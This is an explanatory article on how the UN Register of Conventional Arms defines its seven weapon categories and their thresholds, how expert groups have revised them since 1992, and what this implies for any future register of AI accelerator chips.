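# How the UN arms register defines and revises its weapon categories, and what that implies for reporting AI chips

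## What is the UN arms register, and who can change what it covers?

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a voluntary reporting system in which governments tell the United Nations each year which major weapons they exported and imported. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, created it in 1991. "Conventional" excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Register covers seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Each category has a technical description, often with a threshold, such as a calibre or weight, at which an item becomes reportable.

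Those descriptions date from the end of the Cold War, and weapons have changed since. A group of government experts reviews them about every three years and can recommend a change only if all its members agree. The record of these reviews also matters outside arms control, because an international register of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, would need its own thresholds. The performance of those chips changes much faster than that of tanks.

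UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which collects the reports, counts 175 member states that have reported at least once, though this does not show how many report regularly. It estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. But at the opening of the latest review in December 2024, the chair, María Jimena Schiaffino of Argentina, told the experts that participation had reached its lowest level since the Register began (Ebo 2024, *Group of Governmental Experts*).

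### What governments report

In 1988 the Assembly ordered an expert study of arms transfers. The experts recommended a universal register, arguing that openness would build confidence and reduce the risk of misperception. The Assembly acted on their advice in resolution 46/36 L of 9 December 1991 (United Nations, 2000).

In the resolution, the Assembly "called upon" all member states to report their exports and imports in the seven categories every year. It only "invited" them to add any available information on their military holdings (the weapons already in their arsenals), procurement through national production (weapons bought from their own industry) and relevant policies. In 1991 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to keep this background information for member states to consult on request, and did not plan to publish it. A year later, the panel that worked out the procedures recommended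 making the annual report public, including the background information.

So the Register is mainly a record of trade. If a country imports forty tanks, both it and the seller should report them, but if it builds forty tanks for its own army, reporting them is voluntary. The Assembly recognised this imbalance and described the arrangement as holding "pending the expansion of the Register". That expansion had still not happened twelve years later, when the 2003 expert group could not agree to raise the status of holdings and national production, according to the report of that year's review (United Nations, 2003).

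The register treats small arms and light weapons, from pistols to light mortars, separately from its seven categories. UNODA calls this arrangement "7+1".

The Register rests on General Assembly resolutions rather than a treaty, so a government that sends no report breaks no legal obligation. Reporting a sale doesn't restrict it either. The 2000 expert group described the Register as a confidence-building measure, not a control mechanism, and said that taking part was a way for states to signal that they were ready to discuss this side of their security policy with others.

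Although reporting to the Register is voluntary, its category descriptions are also used in places where they carry more weight. In June 1999 the Organization of American States adopted a convention on transparency in weapons acquisition with categories identical to the Register's. Some governments dislike this borrowing. According to a machine-made transcript of an October 2025 debate, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate praised the Register as a transparency mechanism but was sceptical of widening its scope, partly because others had used it for purposes outside that scope, such as setting the parameters of arms embargoes. Changes to the Register can therefore have binding consequences elsewhere, which gives a cautious government a reason to read every proposed change closely.

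Returns to the register are due on 31 May and cover the previous calendar year (the first deadline, in 1993, was 30 April). Officials can file them through a secure website. A state with nothing to declare can submit a nil return, which is useful because a state that files nothing may have had no trade or may have no interest in reporting. UNODA also accepts a rolling nil return, valid for three years, from states that do not intend to export or import any major conventional arms during that period.

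### Adjustment and expansion

Changes to the Register are of two kinds, adjustment and expansion, a distinction that dates from the Assembly's instructions to the first review body, a panel of governmental technical experts that met in 1992. The panel was to make any adjustments "necessary for the effective operation of the Register" to the annex of resolution 46/36 L, which held the category descriptions. It was also to report on how to carry out an early expansion, which meant adding categories of equipment and including data on holdings and national production.

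An adjustment rewrites the description of an existing category, while an expansion adds a new category or gives a new kind of information the same status as transfers. The Assembly told the panel to make adjustments, but asked only for a report on how an expansion might be done.

The 2003 review produced two clear adjustments. The experts lowered the threshold for large-calibre artillery, and they added man-portable air-defence systems (MANPADS), anti-aircraft missiles that one person or a small team can carry and fire, to the category of missiles and missile launchers. To a layman, MANPADS look like a new kind of weapon, since no government had been asked to report them before, and the experts could conceivably have argued over a new category for them. The change counted as an adjustment because the experts put them in an existing category. Whether a change is an adjustment or a new category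 therefore depends largely on whether the weapon can be fitted into a category that already exists. Armed drones could be counted as aircraft, but small arms had no obvious category, and giving them full status would take an eighth.

Some proposals fall outside both kinds. In December 1999 the Assembly asked that the next expert group, in 2000, consider transparency in weapons of mass destruction, particularly nuclear weapons. The group heard several proposals, including one to cover bombers and other delivery systems. It acknowledged that transparency mattered for such weapons, but noted that the Register covered only conventional arms and returned the question to the Assembly.

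### How a review runs

The General Assembly has the formal power to change the Register. It wrote the category descriptions and could presumably rewrite them by a vote, but in practice it has left the drafting to expert groups, as it did in the 2024–2025 review.

On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/69, "Transparency in armaments". In the operative paragraph, which UNODA reproduces, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the Register's operation, relevance and further development with the help of a group of governmental experts. The group was to meet for three separate weeks, "within existing resources", in time for a decision at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. The group first met two years after the resolution was adopted.

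Next, the Secretary-General appointed the experts, who are mostly serving officials. The United Nations report of 2003 names that year's members, who came from 24 countries and mostly from foreign or defence ministries. The group included people from all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as from India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Russia sent a different person to each of the three sessions, which suggests that the seat belonged more to the government than to the individual.

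In October 2024 the secretariat emailed the group's experts to say that Schiaffino was ready to serve as chair, and started a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. Nobody did, and the group formally elected her on its first morning. By her account, Argentina had already chaired the group five times.

The group then held three sessions, in New York on 9–13 December 2024, in Geneva on 17–21 February 2025 and in New York again on 12–16 May 2025. According to Ebo, Schiaffino told members that the first week would be close to brainstorming. They would review the 2022 group's recommendations, make new proposals and gauge which ones everyone could accept, and some would take drafting home as "homework". In Geneva they would develop proposals into possible recommendations and read early drafts of the factual chapters. They would then consult their capitals. They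 would settle the conclusions and recommendations and adopt the report only in the last week.

The group decided by consensus, so a single member could keep a change out of the report. Its meetings were closed. The consensus rule appeared in a paper on working methods, which justified it as past practice, and the members approved that paper without objection on the first morning. The paragraph of Resolution 77/69 that set up the group does not mention consensus.

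Outsiders could speak if the group agreed, but only in informal sessions, and they had to leave before the formal meeting resumed. In the first week, Sarah Grand-Clément of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was scheduled to speak on the Register's scope, including uncrewed maritime systems. James Bevan of Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, was to cover ammunition. The other guests listed for that week came from research institutes, regional organisations and the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, a separate and binding agreement on arms exports. The list included no manufacturers. Paul Holtom, also of UNIDIR, was the group's technical consultant throughout.

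Three weeks is a short time to cover seven categories plus small arms, and earlier groups had more. The 2000 and 2003 groups each met for five weeks, in one session of one week and two sessions of two weeks.

After the final session, the report goes to the Assembly with a covering note from the Secretary-General. A draft resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025) lists "Transparency in armaments" among the 60 draft resolutions that the committee recommended that autumn, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/28. The Assembly does not always endorse a report. It endorsed the recommendations of the 1992 panel and the 1997 group, but only "took note" of the 1994 report, a phrase that in UN usage commits nobody to the contents.

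Last, governments apply any changes when they fill in their returns. For the 2024–2025 review, the first deadline after the Assembly's decision was 31 May 2026, nearly three and a half years after the mandate. The returns due then covered weapons shipped in 2025.

### The reviews so far

The 1992 panel and eleven expert groups have reviewed the Register. Each report has a UN document symbol, such as A/64/296 for United Nations (2009), where "A" stands for the General Assembly and 64 for its session. Under the "seven-plus-one formula" in the table, states in a position to do so report small arms transfers alongside the seven categories.

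| Review | Report | Resolution that followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 panel | A/47/342 | 47/52 L | Set the procedures for annual returns, which began in 1993 |
| 1994 | A/49/316 | 49/75 C | No change to the categories |
| 1997 | A/52/316 | 52/38 R | No change to the categories |
| 2000 | A/55/281 | 55/33 U | No change to the categories; weapons of mass destruction left to the Assembly |
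| 2003 | A/58/274 | 58/54 | Lower artillery threshold; MANPADS added to the missile category |
| 2006 | A/61/261 | 61/77 | Lower warship threshold |
| 2009 | A/64/296 | 64/54 | No change to the categories |
| 2013 | A/68/140 | 68/43 | Examined where armed drones belong |
| 2016 | A/71/259 | 71/44 | Armed drones named in the combat aircraft category; seven-plus-one formula introduced on trial |
| 2019 | A/74/211 | 74/53 | Seven-plus-one formula kept |
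| 2022 | A/77/126 | 77/69 | Description of small arms and light weapons |
| 2024–2025 | A/80/121 | 80/28 | Report sent to the Assembly, which scheduled the next review |

Reviews have taken place every third year for most of the period, with one longer gap between 2009 and 2013, but their results have been much less regular. The first three groups to meet after the panel altered no thresholds, and the first change came in 2003. Every adjustment in the table falls within a category that dates from 1991, and there are still seven categories.

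Under resolution 80/28, the next expert group will meet between late 2027 and mid-2028. If the Assembly takes up the group's report in autumn 2028, as it did with the previous group's report in autumn 2025, any new description would first apply to the returns due on 31 May 2029.

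## What do the seven categories cover, and how does a threshold work?

An official who fills in a return has to check each weapon the country bought or sold against seven short descriptions. All seven fit on two pages of the 2003 expert group's report, and the only later changes concern warships and armed drones.

### The descriptions in force

The Register defines a battle tank as a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle on tracks or wheels, with high cross-country mobility and a high level of self-protection. It must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have a main gun of at least 75 mm calibre (the internal width of the barrel). The gun must fire at high muzzle velocity, straight at a target the crew can see.

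An armoured combat vehicle must be self-propelled, armoured and capable of travelling cross-country. It must also either be designed and equipped to carry a squad of four or more infantrymen, or have a missile launcher or a built-in weapon of at least 12.5 mm calibre. The category has no minimum weight, so governments should report a 12-tonne vehicle with a 90 mm gun here even though it is too light to count as a tank. The 16.5-tonne threshold for tanks therefore mostly determines which of the two categories a vehicle belongs in, and rarely whether a government should report it at all.

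Large-calibre artillery covers guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple-launch rocket systems, which fire salvos of rockets from a bank of tubes. The calibre must be 75 mm or more, and the weapon must hit surface targets mainly by indirect fire, which means lobbing shells or rockets at something the crew usually can't see. This calibre threshold does exclude some weapons from the register's seven categories, because a mortar under 75 mm fits none of the other six. UNODA lists such mortars with small arms and light weapons.

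The description of combat aircraft sets no numerical threshold. It covers fixed-wing and swing-wing aircraft "designed, equipped or modified" to attack targets with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or other weapons. Versions that specialise in electronic warfare, suppressing air defences or reconnaissance also count. Primary trainers, which pilots use to learn the basics, count only if designed or adapted for combat. Fixed-wing armed drones now have their own sub-category, and UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* applies the same "designed, equipped or modified" test to them.

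The attack helicopter category has no numerical threshold either, but it has two requirements. The helicopter must be designed, equipped or modified to attack targets with guided or unguided weapons, and it must have an integrated fire control and aiming system for those weapons. Reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions count too, and the category's heading now includes armed drones with rotors.

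Warships are vessels or submarines "armed and equipped for military use". The threshold is now a standard displacement of 500 tonnes, according to *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom. (Displacement is the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.) A smaller vessel still counts if it can launch missiles with a range of at least 25 km or torpedoes with a similar range.

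The last category covers guided and unguided rockets, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles that can deliver a warhead at least 25 km away. It also covers equipment designed or modified specifically to launch them, unless that equipment is already part of something in the other six categories. Remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of these missiles are included. Ground-to-air missiles are excluded, except for MANPADS (portable anti-aircraft missiles), which form a separate sub-category with no minimum range.

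A single delivery can appear under two categories in a country's return. A United Nations (2001) information booklet for officials gives the example of a 210 mm multiple rocket launcher sold with thirty rockets that reach 30 km. The launcher counts as artillery because of its calibre, and the rockets count as missiles because of their range. If the rockets reached only 20 km, the return would include only the launcher.

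### Weapons for a large offensive

Two events in 1990 shaped this list. Iraq invaded Kuwait with weapons it had largely bought abroad, in deals that were legal at the time. The same year, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which set limits on several types of heavy weapon. *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Wezeman, 2003) describes the treaty as a significant technical model for the Register. According to *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf, 1993), a study of the first year of reporting, the first five categories closely follow the treaty's, and the Register's drafters added warships and missiles.

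Ambassador Hendrik Wagenmakers, who chaired the 1992 panel, said the focus was on weapons "indispensable for surprise attacks" and large offensives. He added that such weapons are relatively easy to identify, define, record and monitor. Another reason, according to Wezeman, is that major weapons are so visible that official figures on them seldom reveal serious secrets.

Panel members who wanted to add or remove a weapon often appealed to the Register's focus on offensive systems, but Laurance and colleagues report that they never agreed on a working definition of "offensive". In practice, the Register uses thresholds in tonnes, millimetres and kilometres, which are easier to apply but don't directly measure how useful a weapon is in an attack.

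### What the 1992 panel changed

The panel had members from 17 countries, met for five weeks and was still bargaining on the last day. China, Egypt and most of the other developing countries on it wanted to add to the categories. France, Britain and the United States wanted to stay as close as possible to the annex the Assembly adopted in 1991. The panel kept the seven categories, left the tests for tanks and artillery alone and rewrote the other five.

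| Category | 1991 annex | 1992 panel | In force now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16.5 tonnes and a 75 mm gun | Same | Same |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Squad of four, or a 20 mm weapon, or an anti-tank missile launcher | Squad of four, or a 12.5 mm weapon, or any missile launcher | As in 1992 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 100 mm | Same | 75 mm |
| Combat aircraft | No number; "armed and equipped" to attack | No number; "designed, equipped or modified" to attack | Armed drones added by name |
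| Attack helicopters | No number; guided weapons only | No number; guided or unguided weapons | Armed drones added by name |
| Warships | 850 tonnes | 750 tonnes, or less with missiles or torpedoes that reach 25 km | 500 tonnes, or less with missiles or torpedoes that reach 25 km |
| Missiles and launchers | 25 km; guided rockets and missiles only | 25 km; unguided rockets added, ground-to-air missiles excluded | MANPADS added without a range test |

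The panel lowered the calibre threshold for weapons on armoured vehicles from 20 mm to 12.5 mm, and the tonnage threshold for warships from 850 to 750 tonnes. It also applied the missile category's 25 km range threshold to small ships. The new calibre threshold matters because it brings in vehicles armed only with a 12.7 mm heavy machine-gun, a very common weapon.

Herbert Wulf, the panel's consultant and a co-author of *Arms Watch*, describes how the panel defined the warship category. The Malaysian member proposed a threshold of 750 tonnes to include certain corvettes, which are small warships. That still excluded missile-armed fast attack craft, which usually displace about 250 tonnes or less and are transferred in larger numbers than bigger ships. The British member, with American support, argued that the missiles were what mattered and that governments would report those anyway in the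 missile category. Most of the panel wanted the boats included, so it agreed to count vessels under 750 tonnes if their missiles or torpedoes have a range of at least 25 km. Wulf considers this the panel's most far-reaching change to any category.

The panel also added unguided rockets to the category, which in the 1991 annex had covered only guided ones. This change looked minor but had a large effect on the figures. In the first year governments reported 67,838 missiles and launchers, of which 50,328 were unguided rockets that Brazil had sold to Saudi Arabia. Without these and similar artillery rockets exported by Germany, the total falls to 3,776. The panel had also decided that governments should report missiles and launchers as a single figure, so six launchers and 600 missiles become 606 "items". Panel members knew that this was like adding apples and pears, according to Wulf, but Britain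 and the United States insisted on it.

### Four worked classifications

The descriptions combine several kinds of test. A measured test compares a physical property, such as calibre, with a number. A functional test depends on what a weapon can do or what its makers intended, as in "designed, equipped or modified" to attack. Some categories have alternative criteria, so a ship too light to meet the tonnage threshold can still qualify because of its missiles. A few weapons are included or excluded by name, whatever their measurements.

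The artillery category has a calibre threshold, which was 100 mm until 2003. An army could therefore import thousands of 82 mm mortars and its government could truthfully file a nil return. The 2003 group lowered the threshold to 75 mm, partly to make the Register more relevant to Africa, and 82 mm mortars became reportable. A mortar's age, accuracy and range make no difference. The category has covered 120 mm mortars from the start and still excludes 60 mm ones.

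Before 2006, the Register did not cover a 600-tonne patrol ship with a deck gun but no missiles or torpedoes, because the ship was under 750 tonnes and had no weapon that would qualify it despite its weight. The 2006 review cut the threshold to 500 tonnes, which made the ship reportable as long as it was armed and equipped for military use. The same ship with missiles that reach 25 km would have been reportable since the first returns. Some governments reported more than the definition required. In the first year, Malta reported small patrol craft without missiles, which clearly did not meet the definition.

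A tanker aircraft, which refuels other aircraft in flight, does not count because it is not designed or equipped to attack targets. It may weigh far more than any fighter, but the category has no weight test. The Chinese member of the 1992 panel wanted to include tankers, along with reconnaissance, electronic warfare, command and early-warning aircraft, arguing that they add considerably to a country's offensive capability. The argument is reasonable, since a fighter that can refuel in the air can strike much further from home. The panel rejected the proposal, then reached a last-minute compromise that included electronic warfare and reconnaissance versions of combat aircraft, but not tankers. The 2000 expert group discussed such "force multipliers" again but did not change the category.

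An air-defence missile on a truck is not reportable even if its range is 100 km, four times the threshold, because the description excludes ground-to-air missiles by name. According to the United Nations booklet, this exclusion covers missiles on fixed land sites and on wheeled or tracked launchers. The same missile on a ship is reportable. China had asked the 1992 panel to leave out defensive missiles, and the panel accepted the exclusion as part of a general compromise, partly because few ground-to-air missiles then reached 25 km.

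Since 2003, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile with a range of a few kilometres has been reportable, while a long-range one launched from a truck has not. The launch vehicle may sometimes be reportable. The panel changed "anti-tank missile launcher" to "missile launcher" in the category for armoured vehicles, and read literally, the new wording seems to cover armoured air-defence vehicles too. An unarmoured truck would not qualify.

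### What falls outside

Laurance and colleagues measured how much of the trade in major weapons the definitions captured by comparing them with 1992 records from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles data on arms transfers from public sources. Almost all the armoured vehicles that SIPRI recorded met the Register's definition, as did 75 percent of aircraft, 45 percent of ships, 42 percent of helicopters and slightly less than 10 percent of missiles and launchers. Most of the missiles that did not qualify either had too short a range, as all anti-tank missiles did, or fell under the exclusion for ground-to-air missiles. These shares are based on the 1992 text, and the later cut in the minimum tonnage for warships should have raised the figure for ships.

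The Register leaves out some equipment entirely, including radars, bombs and most ammunition. The 1992 panel listed precision-guided ammunition, cluster bombs, fuel-air explosives and remotely delivered mines for later groups to consider, along with tankers and early-warning aircraft.

The Register also covers only complete weapons. Spare parts, components and upgrade kits can add a good deal to a country's military strength, but governments would find them hard to track, and the drafters wanted a register that most countries could manage. According to the booklet, a government need not report a weapon that crosses the border as a full set of parts for assembly, although it may. The Register also leaves out foreign weapons that a country builds under licence, because it treats them as national production. In SIPRI's 1992 records, 42 percent of the armoured combat vehicles came from licensed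 production. India was building submarines under a German licence at the time, and neither country had to report them, though Germany did declare the delivery of a "submarine kit".

### Measured and functional tests

A measured test is easy to apply because officials in both countries, and outside researchers, can look up a mortar's calibre or a ship's displacement. This matters because the UN secretariat files and distributes the returns but does not check them. Functional tests leave more to each government's judgement, and the effect showed in the first year. Neither side reported Switzerland's delivery of PC-9 trainers to Thailand, Brazil's delivery of Tucano trainers to Colombia, or Czechoslovakia's delivery of L-59 jet trainers to Egypt. Governments can disagree about whether an aircraft is a "primary" trainer or one equipped for combat. Air forces had used the PC-9 and the similar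 PC-7 extensively as armed aircraft in Iraq, Guatemala and Myanmar.

Helicopters caused similar trouble. The United States delivered light helicopters to the Philippines, and neither government reported them, although SIPRI's sources were certain that the helicopters were armed. Several countries also seem to have overlooked anti-submarine helicopters, which carry weapons and have the required aiming system. Laurance and colleagues suggest that officials may have followed the ordinary meaning of "attack helicopter", a heavily armed machine, instead of the register's definition. They found no evidence of deliberate cheating and thought governments were using the discretion that the wording gave them.

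The evidence that measured tests improve reporting is less clear than these cases suggest. In the first returns, exporters and importers both reported 90 percent of the tanks, though their totals often differed, compared with 43 percent of the attack helicopters. But both sides reported 67 percent of the combat aircraft, which have no numerical threshold, and only 15 percent of the warships, which do. Many of the gaps arose because one government sent no return or left out the deal, which a better definition could not fix. For 1997, the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, still found that only 40 of 96 exports to other participating countries matched an importer's report. It listed different readings of the seven categories among several causes.

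Manufacturers can design around a measured test. A shipyard could, for example, keep a gun-armed patrol ship out of the Register by building it at 490 tonnes. Avoiding the Register is little reason to do this, since a government that dislikes reporting can leave the line blank. The incentive is stronger where the same definition sets the limits of an arms embargo. A functional test is harder to evade through small changes in weight, and it also covers conversions, such as a training aircraft later fitted with bombs.

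A register of AI accelerators would face the same choice. If it set a limit on operations per second, a chipmaker could design a chip to fall just below it. A description such as "designed to train AI models" would be harder to avoid this way, but governments could disagree about whether it covers chips that suit both AI and computer graphics.

Tests based on measurements also leave out most of what makes a weapon dangerous. An old tank and a new one each count as one tank, and governments don't have to name the model. Britain's first return included several items with the comment "Obsolete equipment for museums", which met the definitions even though they were not going into military service. Armed sea drones are dangerous but mostly fall outside the definitions. García García and her co-authors identified 43 verified attacks by these vessels between 2019 and 2024, at least 22 of them in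 2024. They also reviewed 60 types of uncrewed surface and underwater vessel that countries were developing for military use. None of those with a known weight displaced more than 500 tonnes, and most displaced 10 tonnes or less. Few could launch a missile or torpedo with a range of 25 km, which is the other way for a vessel to qualify. A tonnage threshold low enough to include them would also cover many ordinary armed patrol boats, unless the expert group added a functional test to separate the two.

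## Why did artillery, portable missiles and smaller warships come in only after a decade?

Expert groups reviewed the 1992 descriptions in 1994, 1997 and 2000 without changing any of them. The changes to artillery and portable anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) came in 2003, and the lower warship threshold came in 2006.

New technology does not explain the delay. The lower artillery threshold mainly brought in mortars of 81 and 82 mm, which armies had used since before the Second World War. Experts had also discussed the artillery threshold at every review since 1994. The table shows what happened to the main proposals.

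| Proposal | 1994 and 1997 | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower artillery calibre | 75 mm: no agreement | 75 mm: no agreement | 75 mm adopted; no agreement on 35 mm | No change |
| Lower warship tonnage | 400 tonnes: no agreement | 400 tonnes: no agreement | 400 or 150 tonnes: no agreement | 500 tonnes adopted |
| Shorter missile range | 10 km: no agreement | Under 25 km: no agreement | Under 25 km: no agreement | No change |
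| MANPADS | Part of a wider proposal on ground-to-air missiles | No agreement | Adopted by name | No change |
| Refuelling and transport aircraft | Not among the main proposals | No agreement | No agreement | No change |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No agreement in 1997 | Left to the Assembly | Not proposed | No change |

### The failures of 1994 and 1997

Kervers (1998), a Dutch diplomat who sat in the 1997 group, writes in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* that four proposed adjustments took up much of both reviews. Two would have lowered thresholds, from a calibre of 100 to 75 mm for artillery and from a displacement of 750 to 400 tonnes for warships. A third would have separated missiles from their launchers, which governments had to report as one figure. The fourth would have cut the minimum range of missiles from 25 to 10 km and included ground-to-air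 missiles.

The 1994 group agreed on none of them. It also declined to add anti-personnel landmines, saying the Register was the wrong mechanism for that problem. Its members supported an early expansion in principle, but could not agree to put military holdings and national production on the same footing as transfers. Some experts feared for their countries' security. Some Western delegations rejected the compromises on offer because they thought a weak arrangement would be hard to improve later and preferred to keep full expansion possible.

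In 1997 the experts came much closer to agreement. Chalmers and Greene (1997), in *Developing the UN Register*, report that at an early stage agreement looked possible on thresholds of 75 mm for artillery, 400 tonnes for warships and 10 km for missiles. The two University of Bradford researchers had helped organise a workshop for the group in Tokyo that May. Kervers, however, says that the missile proposals met objections on their merits, but that no expert really opposed the artillery proposal on substance. The artillery proposal had significant support because most artillery in Africa had a calibre between 75 and 100 mm, which the existing threshold excluded.

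The proposal failed because of a dispute about nuclear weapons. Egypt wanted an eighth category, for stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and would not agree to other changes without it. Since the group decided by consensus, Egypt could hold up a change it didn't object to. Some other experts supported its position.

Egypt and Iran argued that few governments in the Middle East reported because they suspected others in the region of having such weapons, and that only openness about those weapons would persuade them to report. The argument has some merit, because a government that believes its neighbour has nuclear weapons will not learn much about the balance of power from a count of tanks. That autumn, Egypt's delegate told the First Committee that this position did not reduce Egypt's support for the Register, according to the United Nations record of the debate.

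Opponents replied that treaties already outlawed chemical and biological weapons and the transfer of nuclear ones. Some experts added that listing nuclear weapons in the Register could lend them some legitimacy, and others feared that the whole exercise would stall. Kervers thought the motives for the proposal were mainly political. Chalmers and Greene point out that Egypt had not reported since the Register's first year. They say some experts accepted losing the adjustments in order to encourage Egypt to resume reporting, though Chalmers and Greene themselves doubted that it would.

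They also blame South Africa and others, which responded by making their agreement conditional on a category for light weapons. According to the group's official UN report, however, nobody proposed a new category of conventional arms, though the experts did discuss how light weapons related to the existing ones. Both accounts could be true if South Africa raised the demand during the bargaining but never formally proposed it.

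### The argument over national production

The 1997 group also failed to settle the older argument about weapons that countries make for their own forces, which they need not report. Lower thresholds make this imbalance between importers and producers slightly worse, since importers are asked to report more but the exemption stays.

In 1991, importers broadly demanded equal treatment, and most of the major arms producers opposed expanding the register to include production and holdings. By 1997, the fourteen experts Kervers lists as supporting the expansion without conditions included those from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all large producers. The resistance came mainly from the non-Western nuclear-weapon states, Russia and China, and from members of the Non-Aligned Movement, many of which imported most of their weapons.

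These opponents doubted the Register's premise that openness makes countries safer. A government with a weak army may well feel safer if its neighbours have to guess how strong it is. Supporters pointed to Europe's experience of confidence-building and argued that totals for seven kinds of weapon would reveal little, since governments did not have to name the models.

Several experts suggested compromises. Italy had proposed including both production and holdings. Poland suggested including only production, Australia suggested letting each government choose how much detail to give, and Japan suggested keeping the information voluntary but introducing a standard form for it. All of these proposals met the same objections. The group reaffirmed the aim of an early expansion, as the 1994 group had done, and left the matter for another review.

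### Doctrine and falling participation in 2000

The 2000 group started from a worse position. The number of governments reporting had dropped from 98 for 1997 to 84 for 1998, the lowest figure so far, and in Africa only 3 of 53 countries had sent a return. According to the United Nations report on the review, 24 countries had reported for 1997 but not for 1998, and 21 of them had filed nil returns for 1997.

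The experts asked whether adjusting the categories would make reporting more complicated and put governments off. This was a reasonable worry, because a lower threshold can lead a country to stop filing nil returns. An official who used to confirm that there was nothing to declare may now have to find out how many mortars the army bought. But the experts also recognised the risk that some governments stayed away because the Register did not cover the weapons that concerned them, and nobody could say which effect would be larger.

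The proposals had also become more ambitious. Some experts wanted to include tanker and transport aircraft, transport helicopters, and armoured vehicles for reconnaissance or command. They described these as "force multipliers", which let a smaller force defeat a larger one, or as means of "force projection", which carry forces to a distant place. The group noted that such equipment might not be offensive itself but could make offensive weapons more effective.

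That raised the question of what counts as offensive, which had already divided the 1992 panel. The 2000 group accepted that the answer depends on a country's military doctrine, its ideas about how it would fight a war. For example, a tanker aircraft can refuel bombers flying to another continent or fighters patrolling their own coast. That left the experts with no common test for deciding which aircraft belonged in the Register, and any government could say that its own doctrine made a particular aircraft defensive.

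The same difficulty affected the proposal to lower the warship threshold to 400 tonnes, which would have covered mine-laying and amphibious vessels. Some smaller ships already had firepower comparable to that of larger ones, but the group also noted that others were coast-guard vessels meant for law enforcement or served only to defend a coast. A 400-tonne ship may be the strongest vessel in a small navy even if it would be insignificant in a large one, and the experts discussed whether the Register should cover only ships that can operate on the open ocean or also those that matter only within a region.

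Most of the discussion about missiles concerned man-portable air-defence systems (MANPADS). The experts examined whether missiles with a range under 25 km, particularly those fired at aircraft, were offensive or defensive, and whether they fell outside the Register's scope. A soldier can use the same portable missile to protect a village from bombing or an invading column from the defender's aircraft.

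Some proposals would also have been hard to fit into the Register's existing categories. A transport plane is not a combat aircraft in the ordinary sense, so including it might have required renaming the category or creating a new one. The group also considered adding two categories for support equipment, which would have expanded the Register rather than adjusted it. One would have covered machines that help in combat, such as bridge-layers, and the other logistics equipment, such as vehicles that recover damaged tanks.

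The group listed proposed adjustments to six of the seven categories, including a 75 mm threshold for artillery, but agreed on none and left the list for the next review. It listed none for tanks because everyone thought the existing description adequate.

### Mortars in 2003

Roberto García Moritán of Argentina chaired the next group, which met between March and August 2003. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had already said in 2002, in a statement for the Register's tenth anniversary reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that governments needed to consider technical adjustments to make the Register relevant in every subregion and increase participation.

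The experts also had reports from five regional workshops held since early 2001. Participants at the West African workshop, in Accra in March 2002, considered small arms especially relevant to their region. The workshop's report noted that lowering the minimum calibre for heavy artillery or the minimum tonnage for warships could also make the Register more relevant to West African countries. Participants at a second African workshop, in Windhoek that June, called for adding small arms and technology transfers as categories. They considered openness about weapons of mass destruction important but thought governments should pursue it outside the Register.

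The 2003 group considered two calibre thresholds for artillery, according to the United Nations report. A threshold of 75 mm would add the 81 and 82 mm mortars that fighters had used widely in recent conflicts, particularly in Africa. A threshold of 35 mm would go much further and include 60 mm mortars, which a few soldiers can carry.

Experts discussed how the lower threshold, 35 mm, would affect the boundary between artillery and light weapons. Governments had not decided how the Register should treat small arms at all, and a government that opposed reporting them could have seen the 35 mm threshold as a way to require some of that reporting under another name. The group chose 75 mm and changed nothing else in the description.

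Choosing 75 mm left part of the African demand unmet. Rifles and machine guns still fell outside the artillery category, and so might a mortar that armed groups could easily carry and hide. The advantage of 75 mm for the negotiators was that it was already the calibre threshold for a tank's main gun, and experts had examined it three times without finding a strong objection.

The change also moved the Register a little away from its original purpose. Kervers had written in 1998 that any adjustment should help prevent build-ups of weapons useful for surprise attacks, but he also accepted relevance to more regions as a reason. The case for including 82 mm mortars rested mostly on this regional relevance. They mattered because people were using them in wars, but few governments would have seen a shipment of them as preparation for a large invasion.

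### MANPADS as an exception

The 2003 group also reached agreement on MANPADS, which had divided the experts three years earlier. In July 2001 UN members had adopted a programme of action against the illicit trade in small arms and light weapons, a class that includes these missiles. Governments had also become much more worried about terrorists shooting down airliners. In November 2002, less than four months before the group first met, attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, fired two shoulder-launched missiles at an Israeli airliner and missed. Kenya and Israel both had experts in the group.

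The experts did not mention the attack in their report. They referred to the 2001 programme and to "exceptional circumstances that have developed in the past and that currently exist". Annan was more direct in his foreword, writing that the change would help keep these missiles out of terrorists' hands.

The existing description left out portable air-defence missiles (MANPADS) because it covered only missiles with a range of at least 25 km and excluded ground-to-air missiles. Removing the exclusion alone would have added long-range air-defence missiles but still left out MANPADS. Lowering the range alone would have added short-range anti-tank missiles. Doing both would have covered nearly all missiles, which several governments did not want.

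So the experts split the category in two. Part (a) kept the old description. Part (b) reads only "Man-Portable Air-Defence Systems (MANPADS)" and does not define "man-portable". The export and import forms gained a separate line for each part, so a government could no longer hide portable missile deliveries within a larger total of rockets.

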